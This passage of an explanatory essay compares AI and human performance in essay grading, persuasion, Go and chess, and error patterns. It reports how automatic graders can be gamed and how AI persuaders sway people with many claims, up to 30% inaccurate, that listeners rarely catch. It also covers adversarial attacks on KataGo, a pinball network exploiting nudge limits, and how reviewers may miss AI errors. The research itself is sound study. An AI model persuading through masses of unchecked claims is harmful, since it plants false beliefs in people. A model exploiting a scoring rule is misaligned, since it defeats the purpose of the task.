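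This is better evidence of what the system rewards than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed one thing and marked the same responses again. It counts strongly against the idea that automatic graders inevitably reward length. But it covers one system and one test, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test. They also designed the system to ignore writing quality, which is irrelevant to teamwork but matters in most essays. A teacher who asks a chatbot for a mark can't assume it will be equally hard to game.

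### Writing to the grader

A student who knew Page's formula could have raised a mark by replacing short words with long ones and adding commas. The proxes predicted the teachers' marks only because, in ordinary essays, they tended to correlate with qualities the teachers valued. That correlation weakens once students write to improve their proxes. In the six-essay example, a student with a poor argument and poor vocabulary gets 1 from the teacher and both programs. If the student adds impressive words but no better argument, the teacher's mark rises to 3 and program B's to 5, while program A's stays at 1.

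How well this works today depends on the grader. On Walsh and Ivan's test, repeating text would have slightly lowered a student's score, while a memorised sentence would have slightly raised it. Correcting every spelling mistake probably raises scores more with the models Mathew and colleagues tested than with their human raters. This could particularly benefit students writing in a second language, and a chatbot can make the corrections for them.

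Chatbots can also write whole essays that score highly with an automated grader. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for an Estonian exam, and 19 of them received the maximum of 27 points. A GPT-based grader used in the exercise gave real students an average of 18.2, while human graders gave them 13.95. High scores from a model therefore don't show how human graders would have marked the model-written essays.

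But human readers can reward such essays too. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three students of Korean language and literature score 24 model-written essays and six student essays with a 100-point rubric. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points higher. Correct spelling and a suitable register accounted for 44.7% of the gap, while the student essays came first or tied for first on creativity and natural phrasing. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a rubric can lead people as well as programs to reward what is easy to get right.

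A school that adopts an automatic grader should therefore not rely on its agreement with teachers on old essays, because students wrote those for teachers, not for the grader. The school can add long words or stock phrases to a few essays without improving the content and see whether the marks rise. It should also repeat the check whenever the model changes. When Sunkavalli switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the average mark for the same Brazilian essays fell by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

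## Persuasion

A reader can give an argument the highest rating without changing their mind, so persuasion researchers measure how much people's views change. They usually ask people how strongly they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, have them talk to a persuader, and then ask again. A control group answers the same questions without a persuasive conversation, because people's answers may shift a little when they think about a topic or fill in the same scale twice.

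Suppose both groups start at an average of 45. Afterwards, the people who talked to an AI average 58 and the control group averages 46. The persuasive effect is 58 − 46, or 12 percentage points. This is an outcome measure, and a moving story, a list of statistics or a convincing lie could all produce the same 12 points.

### From no difference to a clear lead

Studies published up to early 2025 showed no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is close to zero. But results varied widely between studies, so models may have been clearly better in some settings and worse in others.

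Five of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single written message, which left no chance to answer a reader's objections. Both choices probably made the models less persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

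*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in live conversations and found that AI was clearly more persuasive than humans. The study comprised four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people chatted by text about one of ten UK policy proposals without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

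| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

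The models are therefore above human level for these groups in typed conversations between strangers. The chat software may have slowed people down, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A friend or a family doctor might also be more persuasive than a stranger.

### Slowing the model down

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the AI's lead, and tested this in their second experiment by trying to narrow the difference from both sides.

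First, they coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

Then the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed. Adding a delay was simple, but the models didn't reliably obey a word limit. The researchers therefore reset the limit each day to bring the overall average to 51 words:

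next limit = (51 − *p* × average so far) ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the planned conversations already finished. If a model had averaged 57 words over the first half, its limit for the second half would be (51 − 0.5 × 57) ÷ 0.5, or 45 words. The final average was close to the debaters' own.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Effect relative to unrestricted AI (points) |
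|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

(The gap for uncoached debaters is 6.0 here, not 4.6, because this comparison uses only the AI's results from the same experiment.)

The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The researchers randomly assigned listeners to the restricted or unrestricted AI, so this is strong evidence that length and speed caused the lead. It doesn't show how much each contributed, because the researchers changed both at once.

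The restriction also reduced how much the AI could assert. An automated system counted about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the restricted one. Listeners' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of how well the partner understood them fell by only about 7.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). R² was also 0.89 among the human groups alone, but there were only four of them, and they differed in skill and preparation as well as number of claims. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well (R² = 0.75).

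### What the tie leaves open

The restricted AI and the coached debaters got the same result in different ways. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made about 12. The AI had lost about four points when it went from 37 claims to 12, so if the number of claims were all that mattered, the debaters should have done much worse than the restricted AI. They must have made up the difference in another way, perhaps by choosing better arguments or answering the listener more directly. The restricted AI's conversations were also longer, averaging 6.4 exchanges against the debaters' 4.7.

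AI and human persuaders may still share an important method. Claim counts predict persuasion among people too, which suggests that the unrestricted AI does what people do, but much more of it. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was small enough to be due to chance, so a debater who could write 294 sensible words in a second might be just as persuasive.

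However, claim counts describe the conversation, not what happens inside the persuader. A debater may remember a statistic from last week's research, while a model produces it from patterns learned in training. Even if both made the same claims in the same order, their mechanisms could differ as much as Anna's and Chloe's ways of multiplying.

How claims persuade people is also uncertain. Each new claim may strengthen the case a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Listeners may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without judging the claims themselves. All three explanations predict that more claims will persuade more people.

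The explanation may apply to opinions but not to actions. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. Earlier research had found that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. Listeners rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven strategies the researchers asked about, including helping them to plan a donation, so the ratings don't show that information, rather than another strategy, caused the larger donations.

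### Five to ten months later

Most of the change in opinion didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The AI still led by 1.5 points. The effects on donations were no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

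The rate at which the effects faded gives a weak clue about how the AI persuades. If its long, rapid messages had worked by leaving people no time to think of objections, its effect might have faded faster than the human one, since opinions formed without much thought tend to be less stable. The AI kept 14% of its effect, while the human persuaders kept 5%. With effects this small, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the AI's effect faded faster.

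### Conviction and moral language

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave a different explanation for AI's advantage in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people to answer a ten-question quiz while a persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a person.

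Liu and colleagues suggested that Claude won by expressing more conviction. It used more "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", and persuaders who used more of them tended to be more successful. But in the researchers' combined analysis, maximizers accounted for only about 1.4 points of Claude's lead of nearly 8. Word count accounted for an estimated 4.8 points, though this estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14, so length may have mattered here as well.

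In the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, and adjusting for maximizer use didn't reduce its lead, so conviction can't explain why it beat debaters and canvassers. Conviction may still have helped Claude in the trivia quiz, where one confident sentence might settle a question.

DeepSeek V3, a second model in the quiz research, had an overall success rate that wasn't significantly different from that of the human persuaders, but it may have reached that rate through a different process. Its wording, especially its many maximizers, appeared to raise its success by about 3 points, while something unmeasured appeared to lower it by 4 or 5. This evidence is only suggestive, because the human results came from the earlier experiment and the researchers did not vary the wording themselves.

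Researchers had already noticed differences in wording when models were only as persuasive as people. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) compared arguments written by Claude 3 Opus and by people, all taken from an experiment in which the two were equally persuasive. Claude's arguments were about one US school grade harder to read and used more moral language, but were no more positive or negative in tone. Carrasco-Farré summed this up as "no equivalence in process despite equivalence in outcome".

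The two sets of arguments differ in wording, but that doesn't show that they persuaded people in different ways. Readers may have ignored the extra moral words and responded to the same facts in both sets, and Carrasco-Farré makes no claim about what caused the persuasion. The participants also read finished arguments, so Claude couldn't benefit from writing faster.

The differences in style also appear when nobody asks a model to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) compared models' replies in simulated everyday conversations with popular Reddit comments on the same topics. The models appealed to logic in 68.9% of their replies, while people did so in 22.6% of theirs and relied more on negative emotions and personal experience. The study counted techniques but didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, so it doesn't show which approach works better.

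### True and false claims

If a model persuades by making many claims, their accuracy matters. The *Levers* study examined 466,769 claims from conversations in which 19 models discussed 707 political issues. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals on a sample, judged 81% of the claims accurate.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. The researchers tested eight persuasion strategies by putting them in the models' instructions. The most effective was to provide facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. But with this strategy, only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would make 22.5 claims per conversation,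 of which 30%, or about seven, would be inaccurate. In an average condition, the AI made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

The false claims may be a by-product of making more claims, rather than a cause of the persuasion. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims gave no additional advantage once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. In one test, they told a Llama model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

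Listeners are poor at catching the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of reasoning questions with a model. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong did so 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference between them.

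People sometimes notice errors. In the quiz study by Liu and colleagues, Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of its false arguments were also less likely to follow its later advice. But this helps mainly when people already know enough to recognise an error, and they usually ask for advice on subjects they know less about.

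Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, is optimistic about this research because the models relied on civility and evidence, which are better than threats or flattery. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, similarly distinguish rational persuasion, which uses open argument and evidence, from manipulation, which secretly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. But a conversation can look like rational persuasion and still leave someone with seven false beliefs, and listeners who are impressed mainly by the number of claims aren't really weighing the evidence.

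### Matching the safeguard to the mechanism

A developer who knows only that a model beats debaters by four points can't tell which safeguard would reduce the risk. Limits on volume, checks on accuracy and limits on the use of personal data each act on a different mechanism.

In the 2026 experiments, limiting the AI to short, slow replies reduced its effect by about four points, but it remained as persuasive as coached debaters. Such a limit would also make a chatbot much less useful for ordinary work. A developer who wanted to limit only the number of claims would need to keep checking how many a model makes. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message, about 2.9 times the rate in the *Levers* study with the same persuasion instructions, and suggests that its newer model is the most likely reason. It also reports that telling people about a chatbot's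 persuasive intent makes the chatbot less persuasive, so disclosure is another possible safeguard.

Accuracy checks would protect people from false beliefs but might barely reduce persuasion, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. A model could replace each false claim with a true one that favours the same side, so the checks would not help against a campaign that gives voters large numbers of carefully selected facts.

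Limits on personal data would stop a model from tailoring its arguments to a person's age, politics or earlier answers. In the *Levers* study, such tailoring added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found signs of a larger benefit in a much smaller study of short debates. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human persuaders in 64.4% of the debates where the two weren't equally persuasive. *Levers* gives a better estimate for political conversations, but a model that has chatted privately with someone for months might have far more personal information than either study provided.

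None of these measures limits the number of conversations. The persuasion score is an average per conversation, so it doesn't reflect how easily a system can hold more of them. A restricted AI that only matches a coached debater can still talk to thousands of people at once, while the debater can talk to only one at a time.

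## Board games and video games

The result of a game is much easier to establish than a change of opinion. When a program beats a champion at Go, nobody disputes who won, but the program may have played in a way that no person does.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

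### How people and programs choose a move

A strong human player usually considers a few plausible moves, works out how each might continue, and judges the resulting positions with concepts that players can name and teach, such as an eye in Go.

KataGo, a free Go program from 2019, learns by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how it chooses a move. For any position, its neural network gives each possible next move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. In each step of the search that follows, called a visit, KataGo follows promising moves to a new position, gets the network's estimate for that position, and uses it to revise the value of the moves that led there. Without search, the version studied in the paper was about as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players. With 4,096 visits per move, it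 was much stronger than any person.

Like KataGo, people combine intuition with reading ahead. But no person examines thousands of positions before each move, and KataGo learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, not from concepts taught by a teacher.

### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to beginners

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

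A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this. It left stray stones in KataGo's territory, and under the computer rules KataGo then got no points for that area. KataGo, playing without search, passed before removing the stones and lost 99.9% of the games. This looks more like a problem with scoring than a failure at Go, and it was easy to fix. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

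The researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired version of KataGo. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Even with ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The adversary plays Go badly. *Human games* recounts that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it convincingly. Ordinary ratings don't work for such a player. The Elo system, widely used in chess, converts an expected score *p* into a rating difference of 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A score of 0.957 against KataGo would put the adversary about 540 points above it, far out of a novice's reach. The formula works only if anyone who regularly beats a strong player is strong, which is normally true.

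Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to do the same without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* reports that he won 14 games in one set of 15.

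### What KataGo misjudges

The attack takes more than a hundred moves. The adversary lets KataGo surround some of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring but plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99%, and it often collapses only one move before the capture, too late to serve as a warning.

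David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs struggle to judge groups that form a ring, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. He has also proposed that the network learned a local method for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. A local method could fail by counting twice if, for example, each stone passed its neighbour a running count of the empty points around the group. The count would stop at the end of an open chain, but in a ring it could travel all the way round and include the same points again, making the group look safer than it is.

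To locate the error inside the network, Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, which either closed the loop or left it open. The network's activity was similar until its 26th layer, where a few sets of units responded very differently. A version of KataGo retrained on circular groups differed from the original at the same units. This suggests that the problem lies in those units, but only a causal intervention could show that they produce the misjudgement.

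Strong opponents hadn't exposed the weakness because circular groups are very rare in normal play. Setting the trap requires poor moves that would lose to an opponent who saw it coming, so a good player has no reason to try it. Self-play doesn't help much, since a copy of KataGo with the same blind spot will neither set the trap nor punish it. Professionals and amateurs used KataGo for years, apparently without exploiting the flaw. This is an extreme case of underspecification, because normal games could hardly distinguish a program that understood circular groups from one that didn't.

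Several other leading programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt, had the same weakness. Go is one of the hardest board games, so by the contravariance argument few mechanisms should be able to play it well. The programs do seem to have converged, but on an error that human beginners can learn to avoid. They were trained in much the same way, so their similarity may come more from the training than from the difficulty of Go.

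### Attempts to repair it

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program.

KataGo's developers had introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting some of its practice games from positions containing circular groups. The retrained program reliably beat the original adversary. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points step by step, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

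| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board* (2024). The table doesn't rank the defences fairly, because each version faced an adversary trained specifically to beat it. For example, the May 2024 version was stronger than the December one, but it faced a different adversary, which built larger rings.

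All the attacks in the table used circular groups. The variations hardly matter to a person, and the same simple advice works against all of them. KataGo learned to counter the versions it had practised against, but not circular-group attacks in general. The transformer lost too, so convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program has little incentive to explore strange positions when its opponent has the same strength and style of play.

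The December 2023 version of KataGo had another weakness that didn't involve rings. An adversary got it to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board prevented it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, which is already enough search for superhuman play, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round experiment at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. More training of this kind might eventually make the flaw too hard to exploit. Nobody seems to have published a newer test for the flaw, so it isn't clear whether the KataGo of late 2026 still has it.

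### A champion's win in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat it, which overlooks Pelrine's wins. Shin had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, he had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns.

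Shin lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points. In the third, he avoided fights, played for territory and won by 11.5 points, according to the Korean report *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (서울신문, 2026). This sound, cautious play protected his lead. The best player in the world needed two extra stones to win this way, while Pelrine could give KataGo nine and still win with the trick.

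羊城晚报 also explains why people avoid fighting KataGo. When it leaves a vulnerable group undefended, opponents are almost certain that it can answer an attack, because they infer from its record that a surprising move is backed by deep calculation. They are usually right, but in the games with circular groups, KataGo left the ring undefended because it had misjudged the danger.

### A pinball score

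*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, a 2019 paper by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, describes a neural network that learned to get very high scores at Atari's pinball game through a much cruder mechanism. The researchers watched the network play and used a method that highlights the parts of the screen that contributed most to each decision. The network got the ball close to a valuable switch without using the flippers, then nudged the table repeatedly so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch.

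A real pinball machine stops play if someone shakes it too hard. The network had learned how much nudging the software allowed. Its points were genuine, and unlike KataGo's evaluation of rings, its method was reliable in the game it was trained on. But the score would be poor evidence that it could play on a real table, or in a version of the game with a stricter limit on nudging. A process measure was both informative and easy to apply here, since watching the network play for a few minutes would make anyone suspicious.

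### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Game programs can also resemble people in ways their designers didn't aim for. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing itself, and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could still accurately read many human chess concepts from its network. This is good evidence that the demands of chess lead people and programs towards some of the same representations, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero uses them to choose its moves.

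*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts that people didn't already have. It extracted patterns from AlphaZero's internal activity and chose chess positions that illustrated each one. There were no words for these concepts, so four of the world's top grandmasters studied them as puzzles, along with some of AlphaZero's calculations. All four then solved more puzzles than before. The study had only four players, and some of the gain could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Still, the experiment suggests that AlphaZero has some concepts that are new to the best human players but that they can learn.

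People may also be able to understand KataGo's weakness. Pelrine could learn the attack because it is a strategy, not a meaningless sequence of moves that happens to make the network fail. People can therefore study and partly understand at least some mechanisms that differ from ours.

### Playing well and playing like a person

Developers who want a program to play like a person have to train it for that. The chess program Maia has a network based on AlphaZero's design, but it learned only from human games and does not search ahead, according to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026). Its first version had separate networks for players of different strengths, so a good network for weak players should make the mistakes that weak players make.

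The usual outcome measure for such programs is move-matching accuracy, or how often the program predicts the move a person played. *UniMaia* (2026) compares the first Maia with versions of Leela Chess Zero, a much stronger program. On three of four sets of positions, Leela matched the human move 23% to 30% of the time and Maia 32% to 37%. On the fourth, Leela did slightly better, with 36% to 39% against Maia's 34% to 36%. Part of the overlap is unsurprising because a beginner and a champion would make the same obvious move in many positions.

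No program could match close to 100% of human moves, because even the same amateur doesn't always make the same move in the same position, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out. Matching more human moves doesn't establish that Maia chooses them as people do. But these programs show that playing strength and human-likeness are separate targets. The KataGo project has pursued both. *Matilda* (2026) describes a second KataGo network that predicts the moves of human Go players of a given strength and period.

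### How much the losses matter

People have blind spots too, but no champion has faced an opponent who could practise as the adversary could. It could play a frozen copy of KataGo any number of times and check in advance how the copy would reply. Nobody knows how often a champion would lose to such an opponent. A champion can, however, learn during the match. After losing a large ring of stones, they would watch for it happening again, while KataGo's network stays the same from game to game.

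KataGo is still strong in ordinary games despite these losses. If one opponent in a thousand uses the attack and wins 95% of the time, KataGo will lose only about one extra game in a thousand, and a club that uses it to review members' games can ignore the problem. But if a website offered a prize for beating KataGo, it would attract people who know the attack, and KataGo would lose more often.

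## Errors and choices compared in finer detail

KataGo and a human champion both win nearly all their ordinary games, but they make mistakes in different kinds of position. Researchers can look for such differences by comparing which questions two systems get wrong, which wrong answers they give and how their choices change during a task. A mismatch in these details can show that systems with equal scores work differently, but a close match is much weaker evidence that they work the same way.

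### Error consistency

Suppose two systems each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on about 81 questions (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) and both wrong on about one (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they will agree on 82% by chance. "Agree" means only that both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency measures how far the agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

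| Mistakes in common | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many as chance predicts | 81 | 18 | 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Two of ten | 82 | 16 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Eight of ten | 88 | 4 | 8 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Two systems this accurate would agree 82% of the time by chance, so their 84% agreement gives a κ of only 0.02 ÷ 0.18, or 0.11.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used this measure to compare people with neural networks that recognise objects. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. In one experiment, the pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331, while ResNet-50, a standard network, averaged 0.068 when paired with people.

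The network CORnet-S did no better, with a κ of 0.066, although its designers modelled it on the visual system and it led the Brain-Score ranking of brain-like networks. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so it made much the same mistakes as an ordinary network. These networks are old, and later ones may be closer to people. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 follow-up in which networks trained on more data made more human-like mistakes.

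The human figure of 0.331 is far below 1, although people presumably recognise objects in broadly similar ways. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a newer study of visual grouping, κ between pairs of people averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A model whose κ with one person is 0.2 could therefore be as close to that person as some other people are.

Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. Similar errors aren't sufficient because different methods can give identical results, as Anna's and Chloe's do. They are necessary only if the errors come from the strategy itself. For example, pupils who share Anna's method but make mistakes on different sums could have a κ close to 0.

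Differences in accuracy also limit how high κ can be. Suppose a model gets 99 of 100 questions right and people get 80 right. Even if the model's only mistake is on a question that people also miss, κ is (0.81 − 0.794) ÷ 0.206, or about 0.08. An evaluator therefore learns little from a low κ when the model is much more accurate than people, unless the questions are hard enough to make the model fail more often.

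Another weakness of κ is that it counts two different wrong answers as agreement, as Goel and colleagues point out. Suppose two models answer the same 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly but always choose different wrong options on the other 30. Their κ is 1, but Goel and colleagues' measure, which compares the answers themselves, gives 0.375 if each model puts all its confidence in the option it chooses.

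In memory tests, people and models may fail on the same trial in different ways. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), 87% of the models' incorrect recalls had the right length, compared with 55% of people's. People therefore lost or added items more often, while models usually recalled the right number of items but got some of them wrong.

### Where language models make human mistakes

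The strongest evidence that people and models make the same mistakes comes from everyday reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup will get colder, but people and models often chose "warmer". Both did well when the soup was on the stove. Both also did better at working out directions from a distant city than from a nearby painting, although the logic is the same.

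People averaged 71%. The model that matched them best, Gemma 4 12B, averaged only 61%, but its results across question types correlated with theirs at 0.89. Inattention is unlikely to explain the human errors, because people in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, and even justified them.

Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models and found some units that responded to particular content, such as whether the landmark was a city or a painting, and others that responded to the structure of the situation. They disturbed each kind and measured how the models' resemblance to people changed. The content-sensitive units contributed disproportionately to the resemblance. The researchers conclude that people and models both reason largely by matching patterns.

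This is stronger evidence than matching errors alone because it includes a causal intervention, but the researchers intervened only on the models. They infer the human mechanism from behaviour, and people could make the same mistakes for another reason, such as assuming that a question wouldn't mention the stove unless it affected the soup.

The resemblance also weakens as models improve. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87% on these scenarios but matched people's answers less well. This may be partly because they made fewer errors to compare. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found a similar "sweet spot" in sentence comprehension. Only models of intermediate ability had trouble mainly with the sentences people find difficult. Weak models also failed on the easier versions used for comparison, and strong models handled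 both.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to reconstruct the rules behind people's and models' wrong answers to ARC puzzles. They worked backwards from each wrong grid:

1. They started with a program that solves the puzzle correctly.
2. They asked a language model to propose small edits to the program that might produce the wrong grid.
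3. They ran each edited program and kept it only if it reproduced that grid exactly.

This worked for about half of the wrong answers they analysed, both human and machine. Judging by the programs, people and models often simplify the intended rule or settle for one that fits only some of the demonstrations. In one puzzle, the solver has to work out which of eight rotations and reflections fits the surrounding cells, but some people's answers matched a program that always used the same one.

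The editing procedure tends to shorten programs anyway, so LeGris and colleagues measured how much it shortened them when the target was the correct grid. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, programs edited to produce the correct grid were 5% shorter than the originals, while programs edited to produce human errors were 19% shorter. The simplification is therefore probably real. In about 1.7% of the reconstructed human errors, the program fitted every demonstration, so those people may have found a rule as consistent with the evidence as the official one.

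But even an exact wrong answer doesn't identify a unique rule. For half of the reconstructed human errors, at least two different programs produced the same wrong answer. Each program describes a rule the person may have applied, but LeGris and colleagues say it doesn't show how the person arrived at that rule.

### Looking for mistakes in the wrong places

Error patterns matter to anyone who checks an AI system's work. Suppose a system gets ten of 100 answers wrong, and a reviewer has time to recheck only 20 questions and picks the ones people find hardest. The reviewer might find eight of the ten mistakes if the system has trouble with the same questions as people, but should expect to find only two if its mistakes are unrelated to human difficulty.

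The second case is plausible. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly with "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch". A reviewer would have little reason to recheck such an easy question.

Asking another model to predict which questions people find hard may not help. According to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), larger models aren't reliably better at estimating how hard questions are for students. Models tend to agree with one another instead, and they have trouble ignoring what they know when told to imitate a weak student.

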